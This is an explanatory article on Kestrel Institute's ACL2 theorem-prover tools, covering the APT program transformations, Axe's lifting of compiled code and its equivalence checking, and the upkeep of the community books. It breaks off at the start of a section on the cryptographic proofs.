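# Kestrel Institute's ACL2 tools: APT, Axe, ATC and the Kestrel books

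## ACL2, its community books and Kestrel's part in them

Kestrel Institute is a non-profit research institute in Palo Alto, California, that develops ways to prove that software meets its specification. Its general-purpose tools now run inside ACL2, a theorem prover whose logic is also a programming language. APT transforms programs and proves each change correct, Axe turns compiled code into logic and checks it against a specification, and ATC generates C code with a proof of its correctness. Kestrel distributes these tools, along with the many smaller libraries they depend on, in ACL2's community books, a shared open-source library.

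ACL2 is a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs and, within limits, finds them. Its developers, Matt Kaufmann and J Strother Moore, have retired from the University of Texas at Austin but still work on the system. Much of its industrial use has been in hardware. *The Strengths of ACL2 and Its Path to the Future* (Hunt and Slobodova, 2025) reports that engineers at Arm, Centaur Technology and Intel have modelled processor designs in ACL2. The work at Centaur and Intel included specifications of several thousand micro-operations, the small internal steps that make up a processor's instructions.

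### Programs that are also definitions

ACL2's language is a subset of Common Lisp without side effects, so a function computes a result from its inputs and changes nothing else. Lisp puts the function's name first inside the parentheses, so 1 + 2 is written `(+ 1 2)`. The following function joins two lists.

```
(defun app (x y)
  (declare (xargs :guard (true-listp x)))
  (if (endp x)
      y
    (cons (car x) (app (cdr x) y))))
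```

Here `endp` tests whether a list is empty, `car` gives its first element, `cdr` gives the rest, and `cons` puts an element on the front of a list. Running `app` on the lists (1 2) and (3) gives (1 2 3). The definition is also an equation in ACL2's logic, so `(app x y)` equals the body of the definition for every `x` and `y`.

Before accepting the definition, ACL2 must prove that the recursion ends. `app` calls itself on `(cdr x)`, which is smaller than `x` whenever `x` is not empty. Sizes are natural numbers, so they cannot shrink forever. Without this requirement, ACL2 could accept a function `f` with `(f x)` defined as `(+ 1 (f x))`. Some number would then equal itself plus one, and ACL2 could prove any statement from that contradiction.

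The `:guard` line specifies the function's intended inputs, in this case those where `x` is a proper list. The guard does not affect the logical equation, since every ACL2 function has a value on every input, but it does matter for execution. Once ACL2 has proved that each call in the body satisfies the guard of the function it calls, the compiled Lisp code can run directly, with the same results as the logic.

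A theorem about `app` looks like this:

```
(defthm app-assoc
  (equal (app (app x y) z)
         (app x (app y z))))
```

ACL2 proves it without help, by induction on `x`. If `x` is empty, both sides reduce to `(app y z)`. Otherwise ACL2 assumes the equation for `(cdr x)` and unfolds the definition of `app`. The left side becomes `(cons (car x) (app (app (cdr x) y) z))` and the right side becomes `(cons (car x) (app (cdr x) (app y z)))`, which are equal by the assumption.

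From then on `app-assoc` is a rewrite rule, and ACL2 replaces any expression that matches the left side of the equation with the corresponding right side. The rule's author chooses the direction. If someone also proved the reversed equation as a rule, the prover could loop, so a good library chooses one preferred form for each kind of expression and directs all its rules towards it. Most of the skill in using ACL2 lies in designing such rules. The prover handles routine steps by itself, and for anything harder the user supplies intermediate theorems that become rules.

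Commands such as `defun` and `defthm`, which add definitions and theorems to the prover's database, are called events. In the ACL2 manual, a book is a `.lisp` file of events. To certify a book, ACL2 carries out every proof in it, after which other books can load the results without repeating the proofs. An author can mark an event as local, which makes it available to proofs inside the book but not to anyone who loads the book. According to ACL2 (2025), the community books are the canonical collection of such books.

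### Formal models and the trusted base

ACL2 can reason directly about ACL2 functions, but to reason about a C program or a compiled binary, it needs a formal model of the language or machine. The model defines in logic what programs in that language or for that machine do. The usual model of a processor has a data structure for the machine's state (registers, memory, the address of the next instruction) and a function that takes a state and returns the state after one instruction. Running a program means applying that function repeatedly. A theorem about the program might then be that if the machine starts with this code in memory and the number *n* in a particular register, that register holds *n* squared on return.

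ACL2 functions can be executed, so models written in ACL2 can be too. Yahya Sohail and Warren Hunt reported at the 2025 ACL2 Workshop that their partial model of the x86 processor family boots Linux and runs many user programs. They check the model by co-simulation, running the same code on it and on another implementation and comparing the results. People have used the model to verify a word-count program and a supervisor program that moves data by changing the tables that map memory addresses.

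Few models are that complete. Kestrel's model of RISC-V, an open processor design, covers the basic 32-bit and 64-bit instructions, plus multiplication and division. As of 2025, it left out the instruction that programs use to call the operating system. It also treated all memory as readable and writable, so a proof using the model could not rule out a crash caused by writing to protected memory.

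Limits of this kind belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proved result to hold of the real program. For a theorem about x86 machine code, that includes ACL2, the Lisp system and hardware it runs on, the x86 model, and the specification, which has to express what its author intended. Booting Linux on a model is good evidence that the model is correct, but it tests only the instructions and situations that Linux produces. A proof-generating tool can stay outside the trusted base because it outputs a proof with each result for ACL2 to check. A bug in the tool therefore normally leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. The user still has to read the theorem and check that it is the right one.

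### Kestrel Institute

Kestrel came out of Stanford in 1981, founded by Cordell Green. Most of its money comes from the US government. Kestrel Institute's *Report on Audit of Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes about 92% of revenue to government research contracts and grants, and 79% to a single project. The only listed federal award large enough to be that project is an Air Force contract titled "Fight Tonight". The title doesn't show how much of the money, if any, pays for work on ACL2, and Kestrel has a separate line of research on planning and scheduling software. In the tax filings on ProPublica's *Kestrel Institute* page, revenue peaks at $7.2 million in 2013, falls to $2.4 million in 2019 and is $3.9 million in 2024.

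Alessandro Coglio, Eric Smith and Eric McCarthy lead Kestrel's ACL2 work. Smith, chief executive since about 2020, wrote the first version of Axe for his doctorate at Stanford. Coglio works on models of programming languages and on code generation. He and McCarthy have written about Yul, a language used in compiling programs for the Ethereum blockchain, and both also work at the company Provable. Other contributors include Stephen Westfold, Kestrel's associate director, and Grant Jurgensen, who has been building a faster library of finite sets.

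Kestrel Institute was deriving programs from specifications long before it took up ACL2. Its method is refinement, which starts from a specification and moves towards a program in steps that each preserve what the specification requires. A chain of such steps is a derivation. KIDS, one of Kestrel's earlier systems, gave automated support for developing correct and efficient programs in this way. Specware, a later system, based the method on category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. In Specware, the structures are specifications and the maps are refinements. Kestrel Institute's *Our Research* lists both systems and presents APT, which is built on ACL2, as the latest development in the same line.

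Synthesizing programs inside a prover changes what a user has to trust. With a stand-alone synthesis system, the user must trust the code that carries out its steps or, if the system exports proof obligations to a separate prover, the translation as well as the prover. In ACL2, the specification, every intermediate version and the final functional program are written in one language, and the correctness of each step is stated as an ordinary theorem in that language.

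### What the Kestrel books contain

Besides APT, Axe and ATC themselves, the `kestrel` directory of the community books holds libraries of several kinds.

| Kind | Some directories | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | `bv`, `lists-light`, `arithmetic-light`, `prime-fields` | Operations on bit vectors, lists, numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime, with theorems about them |
| Data types | `fty`, `treeset` | Tools for defining types and functions over them; fast finite sets |
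| Cryptography | `crypto` | Specifications, among them the ChaCha20 cipher and the BLAKE2b hash function |
| Languages | `c`, `java`, `yul`, `remora` | Syntax and meaning of programming languages |
| Machines | `jvm`, `ethereum`, `arm`, `riscv`, `x86` | Models of real and virtual machines; rules for reasoning about x86 code |
| File formats | `json-parser`, `xml`, `executable-parsers` | Readers for data files and compiled programs |
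| Upkeep | `helpers` | Tools that find, repair and speed up proofs |

ACL2's logic has no type declarations like those of C or Java, so theorems can fill up with hypotheses such as "if `x` is a list of integers". The `fty` data-type tools give each type a membership test and a function that converts any other value into some member of the type. If every function applies that conversion to its inputs, most of the hypotheses become unnecessary. Kestrel's extension of Centaur's library includes a generator for functions that walk over a tree and combine what they find. People who model programming languages constantly need such functions, because each program is a tree.

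The largest demand on the basic libraries comes from Axe. Compiled code works on numbers of fixed width, so the expressions that Axe extracts from it consist largely of bit-vector operations. Suppose that a compiler implements an 8-bit addition by adding in a 32-bit register and keeping the low byte, while the specification simply adds two 8-bit numbers. In the notation of the `bv` library, `(bvplus n x y)` is the sum of `x` and `y` cut to `n` bits, and `(bvchop n x)` is the low `n` bits of `x`. The rule that brings the code and the specification together is

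```
(bvchop 8 (bvplus 32 x y))  =  (bvplus 8 x y)
```

It holds because 2^8 divides 2^32, so reducing a sum modulo 2^32 and then modulo 2^8 gives the same remainder as reducing it modulo 2^8 directly. With 300 and 500, both sides equal 32. The library version would cover any two widths where the outer is no larger than the inner.

This rule covers only one pair of operations, one nested inside the other. A similar rule holds for multiplication and exclusive-or, but not for division, because the low bits of a quotient depend on the high bits of the number being divided. Each combination of operations therefore needs its own theorem with its own conditions, and thirty operations make nine hundred ordered pairs. Rules for memory reads and writes, processor flags and the code patterns of particular compilers bring the total into the thousands. A long list of rules takes effort and running time,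 but it doesn't compromise soundness because each rule is a proved theorem.

The helper tools are meant to reduce the work of proving all this. They help to find new proofs and fix broken ones, suggest improvements to functions and theorems, and look for likely mistakes, according to *What's New in the Community Books Since the ACL2-2023 Workshop* (Coglio, Jurgensen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's description doesn't specify whether any of them use machine learning, but there are strong hints that some do. A Kestrel Institute flyer, *Your DARPA-Ready Formal Methods Partner*, advertises AI for creating and repairing proofs and lists PEARLS among the institute's projects for DARPA, the US defence research agency. PEARLS explored how machine learning could help to generate and maintain proofs, according to DARPA's page *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*.

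The idea is older than that project. ACL2(ml), which has no connection with Kestrel, is an add-on for the Emacs editor that shows families of similar theorems as hints and generates auxiliary lemmas. *ACL2(ml)* (Heras and Komendantskaya, 2014) describes two extensions of the tool. ACL2 checks the resulting proof whatever the source of a suggestion, so a learned helper adds nothing to the trusted base, though it can waste time.

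### Size, pace and upkeep

In his 2021 HCSS conference talk, *Proof Robustness in ACL2*, Eric Smith very roughly estimated that the community books contained 90,000 function definitions and 174,000 theorems, and received about ten commits (recorded sets of changes) a day. Coglio and colleagues counted over 7,000 commits, excluding merges, by contributors from all organisations between the workshops of November 2023 and May 2025, or roughly thirteen a day. These figures cover the whole collection, of which Kestrel's books are only a part.

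Kestrel was an active contributor in 2026. Smith (2026), in *[acl2/acl2] c83b86*, a mailing of repository changes, lists about forty commits by Smith and Coglio from 17 and 18 August. Many are tiny, such as renaming a file or adding a single rule. The more substantial ones include a start on modelling calls to the standard C library in the ARM model, and work on Remora, a language for programming with arrays. A merge in May, listed in the mailing from Coglio (2026), in *[acl2/acl2] 6a8c8b*, changed or added thirty files in the bit-vector library.

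Every such change can break a proof somewhere else. Contributions must pass automated tests that rebuild nearly the whole repository before they enter its main branch. As of 2021, replaying all of Kestrel's proofs took a few hours even on a machine with dozens of processor cores. Smith's talk was largely about writing proofs that keep working after such changes. A general rewrite rule tends to keep working, but a hint tied to "Subgoal 3.4" can fail when a small change elsewhere makes ACL2 split the problem differently. Reliability is harder to achieve for tools that generate proofs, because those proofs must succeed in whatever setting a future user calls the tool. Smith's remedy is to have the tool specify in advance exactly which rules and which induction ACL2 may use.

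### Who will keep ACL2 going?

It was unclear at the 2025 workshop whether there would be enough people to do this work. Hunt and Anna Slobodova, who have both used ACL2 for decades, asked the audience who would teach with it, how the community should maintain it after its original authors retire, whether those present expected to be using it in five or ten years, and whether to hold another workshop. They spoke favourably of ACL2 but conceded that its text-based interface does not inspire recently trained engineers, which limits the supply of skilled users. They reported modest teaching numbers, with 28 new users trained that semester at the University of Texas and a similar number at Northeastern University. The workshop drew 68 registrations from more than 30 organisations.

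The other worry was money, since most past maintenance ran through one company, ForrestHunt, and was funded mainly by Centaur and later Intel. Hunt and Slobodova suggested raising funds through gifts from companies that rely on the prover, or through a share of the overhead in research contracts. They also wanted a modern editor interface, more maintainers and a clean-up of overlapping books, perhaps with AI's help.

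The most concrete proposal was for an ACL2 Foundation, which the business meeting of the 2025 ACL2 Workshop discussed. It would be modelled on the organizations that support the provers Lean and Rocq and the verified operating-system kernel seL4. In time it could run the workshops, maintain the website and test servers, accept donations and pay for improvements to ACL2. Coglio and Smith were the contacts for volunteers, and the community's chat server already ran under Kestrel's name. Kestrel has an obvious interest in ACL2's survival, but it is not a secure base for the prover either, since four-fifths of its revenue in one year came from a single project.

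The twentieth ACL2 workshop was scheduled for 16 to 18 November 2026 in Menlo Park, with Smith as one of the organisers. Its announcement, ACL2 Workshop's *20th International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover and Its Applications* (2026), listed tutorials on ACL2 and its libraries for the last day. Researchers with accepted papers had to add their ACL2 files to the community books and disclose any substantial use of AI in writing the paper or doing the work.

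## APT: changing a program and proving the change correct

APT, short for Automated Program Transformations, is Kestrel's library of tools for deriving programs inside ACL2. A derivation starts from a requirements specification s0, passes through intermediate versions s1 to sn, and ends in a program p:

```
s0 ⇝ s1 ⇝ ... ⇝ sn ↦ p
```

The wavy arrow stands for refinement, so anything that satisfies s1 also satisfies s0. Refinement is transitive, so if every step is correct, anything that satisfies sn also satisfies s0. One step might choose an algorithm, and another might replace a data structure or swap an expression for one that has the same value but takes less computation. In many steps both versions are ordinary functions, and refinement means that they are equal. The last arrow is code generation, which Kestrel's ATC does for C and ATJ does for Java. A user who is happy to run Lisp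 can leave this step out.

### Three ways to justify a step

The most direct way to take a step is to write the next version by hand and then prove that it refines the previous one. Coglio and Westfold call this "posit-and-prove" in *Isomorphic Data Type Transformations* (2020). It allows any step a person can think of, but every step needs its own proof, and some of these proofs are hard.

Alternatively, a developer can write a tool that makes the change and prove once that its output is correct for every input. Kestrel has tried this for Yul. The compiler for Solidity, a language for Ethereum contracts, runs a few dozen transformations on Yul code. *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (Coglio and McCarthy, 2025) models three of them in ACL2. It proves, for example, that deleting the unreachable code after a `break` doesn't change what a program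 does. The theorem assumes that the code contains no function definitions, because the deleted part might define a function that reachable code calls.

Proofs of this kind take a lot of work, though less than they used to. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had an AI coding assistant write one in the prover Rocq for a step of a verified compiler. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. The assistant had human guidance, but no human wrote any of the proof. Human experts had spent several months on the closely related proof that the assistant used as a template.

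Each time an APT tool runs, it generates a proof that its result is correct. Proving the tools themselves correct once and for all would be awkward, because APT's simplifier calls ACL2's own rewriter and the proof would have to cover that code as well. With a proof for each run, the user has to trust only ACL2 for that step. The disadvantage is that every run takes proof time and some runs fail, leaving the user with an error and no new function.

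Many transformations can build their proof only if certain facts, called applicability conditions, hold. The user is responsible for getting ACL2 to prove these conditions, which is generally easier than proving the refinement directly. The tool then derives the rest of the proof from them.

### Simplifying a definition

Coglio, Kaufmann and Smith (2017), in *A Versatile, Sound Tool for Simplifying Definitions*, describe `simplify-defun`, which rewrites the body of a function and proves the new function equal to the old one. Their first example is this function:

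```
(defun f (x)
  (if (zp x) 0 (+ 1 1 (f (+ -1 x)))))
```

Here `zp` tests whether `x` is 0 (it is also true of anything that isn't a natural number, so the recursion always ends). The tool defines a new function, `f{1}`, and ACL2 proves a theorem about it:

```
(defun f{1} (x)
  (if (zp x) 0 (+ 2 (f{1} (+ -1 x)))))

(equal (f x) (f{1} x))
```

Both functions are recursive, so a proof that they agree on every `x` would normally use induction. ACL2 might do this easily for `f`, but `simplify-defun` structures the proof in four steps to make it reliable for large functions too.

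1. It simplifies the body of `f` with ACL2's rewriter and records which rules the rewriter used. Using little more than those rules, ACL2 proves that the old and new bodies are equal. Both still call `f`, so this shows that `f(x)` equals 0 if `x` is 0 and `2 + f(x-1)` otherwise.
2. It defines `f{1}` by the same equation, with `f{1}` in place of `f`.
3. It introduces a third function, `f{1}-copy`, about which ACL2 knows only that it satisfies this equation too. ACL2 proves by induction that `f{1}` equals `f{1}-copy`, which is trivial because the two equations match symbol for symbol.
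4. It replaces `f{1}-copy` by `f` in that theorem, which gives the equality of `f{1}` and `f`.

The last step uses functional instantiation, a rule of ACL2's logic. If a theorem holds for an unspecified function that satisfies some constraint, it holds for every function that satisfies the constraint. Step 1 showed that `f` satisfies it, so the theorem holds for `f` without further induction. The proof works because a recursive equation whose recursion terminates has only one solution.

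Some simplifications are valid only under an assumption. For instance, if `x` is assumed to be a proper list, the tool can replace `x` with `nil` where `x` has no first element, because the list must then be empty. The equality theorem then has the assumption as a hypothesis, and ACL2 must also prove that the assumption still holds for each recursive call.

The theorems are useful as rewrite rules in later steps. Another example in the paper starts with a function that builds every pair of items from two lists and then discards the pairs that fail a test. After several transformations, including three calls to `simplify-defun`, the final version tests each pair as it creates it and stores only those that pass. In the last call, the rewriter replaces the original expression with an improved version, then replaces that version with the next, and so on until it reaches the newest.

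Coglio and colleagues reported about 300 uses of the tool by mid-January 2017, not counting artificial tests. The figure doesn't include a failure rate, but it shows that the tool was already being used well beyond toy examples. Later work calls the transformation `simplify`.

### Changing how a function represents its data

Simplification leaves a function's inputs and outputs alone. To change those, APT has `isodata`, which needs tests for the old and new representations, `oldp` and `newp`, and conversions between them, `forth` and `back`. The two representations have to be isomorphic, meaning that the conversions match their members one to one:

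```
oldp(o)  implies  newp(forth(o))  and  back(forth(o)) = o
newp(n)  implies  oldp(back(n))   and  forth(back(n)) = n
```

Suppose the function to be transformed has the form

```
f(x) = if a(x) then b(x) else c(x, f(d(x)))
```

where `a` is the test for stopping, `b` gives the result in that case, `d` makes the argument smaller, and `c` combines the argument with the result of the recursive call. If both the argument and the result are to change representation, there are three more applicability conditions:

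```
oldp(x)               implies  oldp(f(x))
oldp(x) and not a(x)  implies  oldp(d(x))
guard(x)              implies  oldp(x)
```

So `f` must turn old-style data into old-style data, its recursive calls must stay within the old representation, and its guard must admit nothing else. According to ACL2's *APT ISODATA*, the first condition applies only if some result changes representation, and the last only if ACL2 is to verify the new function's guard. Given proofs of these conditions, `isodata` defines a new function on inputs that satisfy `newp`:

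```
f'(x) = if a(back(x)) then forth(b(back(x)))
        else forth(c(back(x), back(f'(forth(d(back(x)))))))
```

Outside `newp` the function returns an arbitrary value. Two theorems relate it to the old function:

```
newp(x)  implies  f'(x) = forth(f(back(x)))
oldp(x)  implies  f(x)  = back(f'(forth(x)))
```

The first theorem holds by induction. In the recursive case, the inner call of `f'` has the argument `forth(d(back(x)))`, so by the induction hypothesis it returns `forth(f(d(back(x))))`. The `back` around the call cancels that `forth`. This leaves `c(back(x), f(d(back(x))))`, which is `f(back(x))` by definition. `back` cancels `forth` only on data in the old representation, so `isodata` needs the conditions on `f` and `d`. Only one of the two theorems may be active as a rewrite rule at a time, since together they could make the prover loop.

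At this point `f'` is worse than `f` because it does the old computation plus many conversions. The user then applies `simplify` to remove the conversions, and may have to supply rules to do so.

Coglio and Westfold use the pair of tools to reverse a loop. Their function `applyn` applies some function `h` to `x` a given number of times `n`, where `n` is at most 10:

```
applyn(x, n) = if n = 0 then x else h(applyn(x, n-1))
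```

The counter runs down from 10 to 0, which is natural for a recursive function, whereas a loop in C would more often count up. The numbers from 0 to 10 are isomorphic to themselves under the map that takes `n` to `10-n`, which is its own inverse. With that map as both `forth` and `back`, the stopping test `n = 0` becomes `10-n = 0`, and the new argument of the recursive call is `10 - ((10-n) - 1)`. After simplification, for `n` from 0 to 10, the result is

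```
applyn1(x, n) = if n < 10 then h(applyn1(x, n+1)) else x
```

A call of `applyn` with 10 thus becomes a call of `applyn1` with 0. Coglio and Westfold concede that a person could write this version by hand and ACL2 would prove the two equivalent automatically. They expect the tools to be more useful with bigger functions, where rules for other parts of the code can interfere with the proof of a handwritten theorem.

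### Carrying the change through a whole program

In a real program, many functions may use the data type that is changing, but most handle it only through a few interface functions. Once those have new versions, the tool `propagate-iso` can construct new versions of the other functions by substitution. The tool must also infer which arguments and results have the type, since ACL2 doesn't record types, and extend the isomorphism to larger structures such as lists of the type.

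Coglio and Westfold's largest example is a planner that sends several drones to visit a set of sites. Each drone's state records its identifier, a graph of possible moves, the sites visited and the path taken. The original version recomputes the drone's current position and the unvisited sites each time it needs them, while the improved version stores both in the state. These two extra fields could contradict the other four, so the new representation allows only records in which they agree, which makes it isomorphic to the original.

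Apart from the functions that read single fields, only the function that adds a new plan to a drone's path directly accesses the state's internal structure. The developers transformed it with `isodata` and `simplify`. The new version removes the plan's sites from the unvisited ones and takes the plan's last site as the current position. `propagate-iso` then completed the transformation, generating 32 functions, 6 isomorphisms and 317 theorems. ACL2 proved all the theorems with the hints the tool supplied.

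This is a good result for automation, but it comes from one program by the tool's developers. The hints are not guaranteed to work. `propagate-iso` first adapts the hints from the original proof, then tries to derive the new theorem from the old one, and finally falls back on the active rules. Coglio and Westfold wrote in 2020 that the tool needed testing on more kinds of examples.

### From machine integers to ordinary integers

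APT can also work in the opposite direction, making existing code more abstract until it is easy to compare with a specification. Machine arithmetic is a frequent obstacle. Specifications usually use ordinary integers, which have no limit, but Java's `int` type has 32 bits, so adding 1 to its largest value, 2,147,483,647, gives a large negative number.

Coglio, Kaufmann and Smith's example is Bresenham's algorithm, which draws a line on a grid of pixels using only integer operations. In their ACL2 version of the Java code, `add32` is 32-bit addition, `int` converts a machine integer to an ordinary one, and `int32` converts back. The following rule replaces machine addition by ordinary addition:

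```
add32(x, y) = int32(int(x) + int(y))
```

The first rule always holds, but it leaves conversions throughout the code. A second rule removes them by replacing `int(int32(i))` with `i`. This rule holds only if `i` lies between −2^31 and 2^31 − 1, so ACL2 must prove that the operation does not overflow before applying it.

For a line from (0, 0) to (a, b), the method assumes 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 1,000,000. Every value in the loop then stays roughly between −2 million and 2 million, and ACL2 proved the bounds automatically, given a loop invariant. Without the assumption, the replacement would be wrong. If `b` were 1.5 billion, `2 * b` would be −1,294,967,296 in Java but 3 billion in the integer version, and the two programs would draw different lines. In other programs, proving that no overflow occurs can be arbitrarily hard. Some code, such as a hash function, is supposed to wrap around, and its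 specification has to include that behavior.

`simplify-defun` changed the operations but left the parameters as machine integers. Coglio and Westfold later used `isodata` to change the parameters too, and the resulting loop uses ordinary integers everywhere except in the call that draws a point. Showing that the method draws the right line requires a separate proof, which is easier on the integer version.

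### Other transformations

ACL2's *Apt*, the overview page in the manual, lists about fifteen further tools, some of them variants or helpers. `tailrec` would be a natural next step for `f{1}`, which has to remember a pending "add 2" for each level of recursion and can run out of stack space. The tool adds a parameter that holds the total so far:

```
g(x, r) = if x = 0 then r else g(x-1, r+2)
```

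Then `f{1}(x)` equals `g(x, 0)`, and a compiler can turn `g` into a loop. The additions now happen in a different order, so ACL2's *APT TAILREC* lists associativity of the combining operation among the applicability conditions. Some variants produce simpler functions but also require that combining the base value, here 0, with another value leaves that value unchanged.

`restrict` adds a condition to a function's guard and wraps the body in a test for it, so that later steps can rely on the condition. In the loop example, `restrict` could have added the limit of 10. According to ACL2's *APT RESTRICT*, the user must show that recursive calls preserve the condition. `finite-difference` works on the same principle as the extra fields in the drone's state. It is for cases where updating an expression's previous value may take less computation than recalculating it, according to its ACL2 manual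 page.

`schemalg` works at an earlier stage, when there is a specification of what a function must achieve but no algorithm yet. The user picks a general form, such as a divide-and-conquer recursion over a list, and the tool generates smaller specifications for the missing pieces. ACL2's *APT SCHEMALG* states the resulting theorem as an implication from the new specification to the old one. The theorem isn't an equality because choosing an algorithm can rule out some solutions that the old specification accepts. For example, the old specification might accept any route between two points, while the new one accepts only some of them.

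Isomorphism is also too strict for some changes of data. For example, if a program represents sets as lists in any order, many lists represent the same set. Coglio and Westfold had only a preliminary design for such cases in 2020, but the manual now documents a tool for them, `expdata`. ACL2's *APT EXPDATA* describes it as more general than `isodata` because one old value may have several new representations.

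### What the user still has to do

In an APT derivation, the user decides which transformation to apply at each point and supplies the key theorems, including the applicability conditions. Kestrel Institute's *Automated Program Transformations* mentions work on heuristics that would explore and choose transformations automatically. According to the manual, some of APT's transformations are still in Kestrel's private files.

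The theorems also depend on the specification at the start of the chain. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, and APT could derive that function with a valid proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The equality theorems guarantee that an optimised function returns the same results, but they do not cover speed or memory use, so the user has to measure those.

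Using APT requires expertise in both ACL2 and APT itself. To address this, Kestrel and researchers at Vanderbilt University developed Syntheto, a language with a syntax closer to Java's (Coglio, McCarthy and colleagues, 2022, *Syntheto*). The user writes specifications and transformation commands in a notebook inside the Visual Studio Code editor. Syntheto translates them to ACL2 and translates the transformed functions back, so the user never has to read Lisp. Its static types handle some checks that ACL2 would treat as proof obligations, and it supports eight kinds of transformation.

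The worked example decides whether a point lies inside a polygon. The specification draws a line from the point to somewhere outside the polygon and counts how many sides the line crosses; an odd number means the point is inside. The derivation turns the count into a tail-recursive function, then makes it work directly on the polygon's corners, and finally replaces the running count with a boolean that flips at each crossing.

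ACL2 proved everything without any hints from the user, but the specification had to include 14 explicit theorems. Seven served as rewrite rules, which the developers thought of after spotting expressions to improve in intermediate results. Finding these rules takes insight that APT leaves to people, and a friendlier syntax doesn't replace it. Coglio and colleagues thought that some of the other theorems were simple enough for a relatively naive user to add, given a readable account of the failed proof. Syntheto could not yet provide one, and it had no way for users to give hints. Its developers called it "just a prototype" and suggested that more people might find it approachable, based only on their own initial experience.

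## Axe: turning compiled code into logic and checking it

Axe starts from an existing program, often compiled and written without proof in mind, whereas an APT derivation usually starts from a specification and ends in a program. Axe first lifts the code into a logical expression that gives the program's output in terms of its inputs. Its equivalence checker then tries to prove that this expression gives the same results as a specification, or a second program, on all inputs.

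Testing cannot establish that. The AES cipher takes a 128-bit block and a key of at least 128 bits, so it has at least 2^256 possible inputs. A billion computers, each trying a billion inputs a second, would need more than 10^51 years to test them all. Smith (2011), in *Axe*, the dissertation that introduced the tool, points out that any good cipher has too many inputs to test exhaustively, because otherwise an attacker could break it by trying them all. The US standards agency NIST validates AES implementations by running tests, which would almost certainly miss an error that affects one input in 2^64. Even that failure rate is unacceptable in cryptography, because a skilled attacker may be looking for such an input.

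### From bytecode to a single expression

A Java compiler produces bytecode, instructions for the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). Axe parses the bytecode into an ACL2 constant and runs it on Kestrel's formal model of the JVM. Because the proof is about the bytecode, the user doesn't have to trust the Java compiler.

The run is a symbolic execution, so the inputs are variables instead of concrete numbers. For example, a method that returns `x + x` compiles to four instructions, which work on a stack of intermediate values:

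```
instruction    stack afterwards
iload_0        x
iload_0        x, x
iadd           (bvplus 32 x x)
ireturn        the method returns (bvplus 32 x x)
```

Axe does all of this by rewriting. It begins with an expression meaning "run this state until the method returns". One rule turns a run into a single step followed by another run, and others replace the step with the definition of the current instruction. Hundreds more simplify the new state. If a branch depends on the inputs, the result contains an if-then-else covering both outcomes. The final expression refers only to the inputs, not to the stack or the rest of the machine.

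That expression can be enormous. Suppose a program repeats `x = x + x` thirty times. Each addition uses the previous result twice, so the full expression, drawn as a tree, has 2^31 − 1 nodes, over two billion. Axe stores it as a DAG, in which each distinct subexpression appears once. The DAG has 31 nodes, one for `x` and one for each addition, and each addition node points twice to the node before it.

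Ciphers produce the same kind of growth because they mix their inputs repeatedly. Smith (2018), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis with Axe and APT*, reports that a lifted AES implementation has 47,898,065,689,733,522 nodes as a tree and 3,646 as a DAG. For the Blowfish cipher, the tree would have more than 10^5186 nodes, and the DAG has 220,639. Axe was originally built because ACL2's own rewriter works on trees.

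### Two ways to handle loops

If the number of iterations has a bound, Axe can unroll the loop. AES runs its main loop 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the key length, so Smith did a separate proof for each length. In each proof, the lifted expression contains one copy of the loop body per iteration, so nobody has to find a loop invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every iteration.

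Hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint, accept messages of practically any length, so their main loops have no useful bound. A user can fix the length at, say, 4,096 bits and unroll anyway, but the theorem then covers only messages of that length. Alternatively, Axe can lift the loop into a recursive function:

```
loop(v) = if exit(v) then v else loop(update(v))
```

Here `v` stands for all the variables and memory that the loop uses. Axe finds `exit` and `update` by executing the loop body once on symbolic values. This requires invariants, for instance to show that an array index stays in range or that two arrays don't occupy the same memory. The lifter guesses some candidate invariants and takes others from the user or another analysis tool. It assumes all of them, lifts the body and tries to prove that each still holds afterwards. If any fail, it discards those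 and starts again with the rest, because the proofs of the rest may have relied on the ones that failed.

This is less automatic than unrolling. According to Kestrel Institute's *Derivation Miner* (2019), the final report on a DARPA project, the loop lifter could handle only loops that use a fixed set of objects in memory. It also had a setting to ignore paths that end in an exception, which the report calls unsound but sometimes helpful for lifting a loop quickly.

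### How the equivalence checker works

The checker needs a DAG for each side, so it first unrolls the recursion in the specification too. It then joins the two DAGs under one equality node and tries to reduce that node to true. The dissertation describes the following process for code that has no loops left.

1. **Rewriting whole words.** Java bytecode has no instruction for rotating a word, so programmers shift it left, shift a copy right and combine the two, using OR, XOR or addition. Axe's rules turn these variants into a single rotation operator. Other rules put long chains of XOR into a standard order.
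2. **Bit-blasting.** Axe replaces operations on words with operations on single bits and simplifies again. It leaves this until after word-level rewriting because bit-blasting hides useful facts. For example, it is no longer obvious from a circuit of single-bit operations that `x + y` equals `y + x`.
3. **Testing.** Axe evaluates the DAG on many random inputs and groups the nodes that always have the same value. These nodes are probably equal.
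4. **Proving and merging.** Starting from the smallest expressions, Axe tries to prove each suspected equality, either with its own prover or with STP. STP is an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides certain kinds of formula, in this case formulas about bit vectors and arrays. After each success, Axe replaces one node with the other.
5. **Splitting.** If the two sides still haven't merged at the top, Axe can pick an if-then-else, assume its condition true in one case and false in the other, and repeat the process for both.

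Suppose one program computes the XOR of `a` and `b` directly, while another computes `(a | b) - (a & b)`, and both use the result to look up an entry in the same table. The two results match in the random tests, and STP proves they are equal. Once Axe has merged them, the two lookups have the same argument, so Axe can merge the lookups without calling STP again. Axe uses the random tests only to choose what to prove, so a coincidental match can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

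This approach suits ciphers because they work in rounds, and programmers rarely optimise across the boundary between rounds. Two implementations may compute round 7 very differently and still agree at the end of it. To prove that they agree, Axe can replace the results of earlier rounds with fresh variables, which gives STP a much smaller formula to check. The new formula is also more general, so proving it proves the original. If the proof fails, the original may still be true, and Axe has to try cutting the expression elsewhere.

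### The cryptographic proofs

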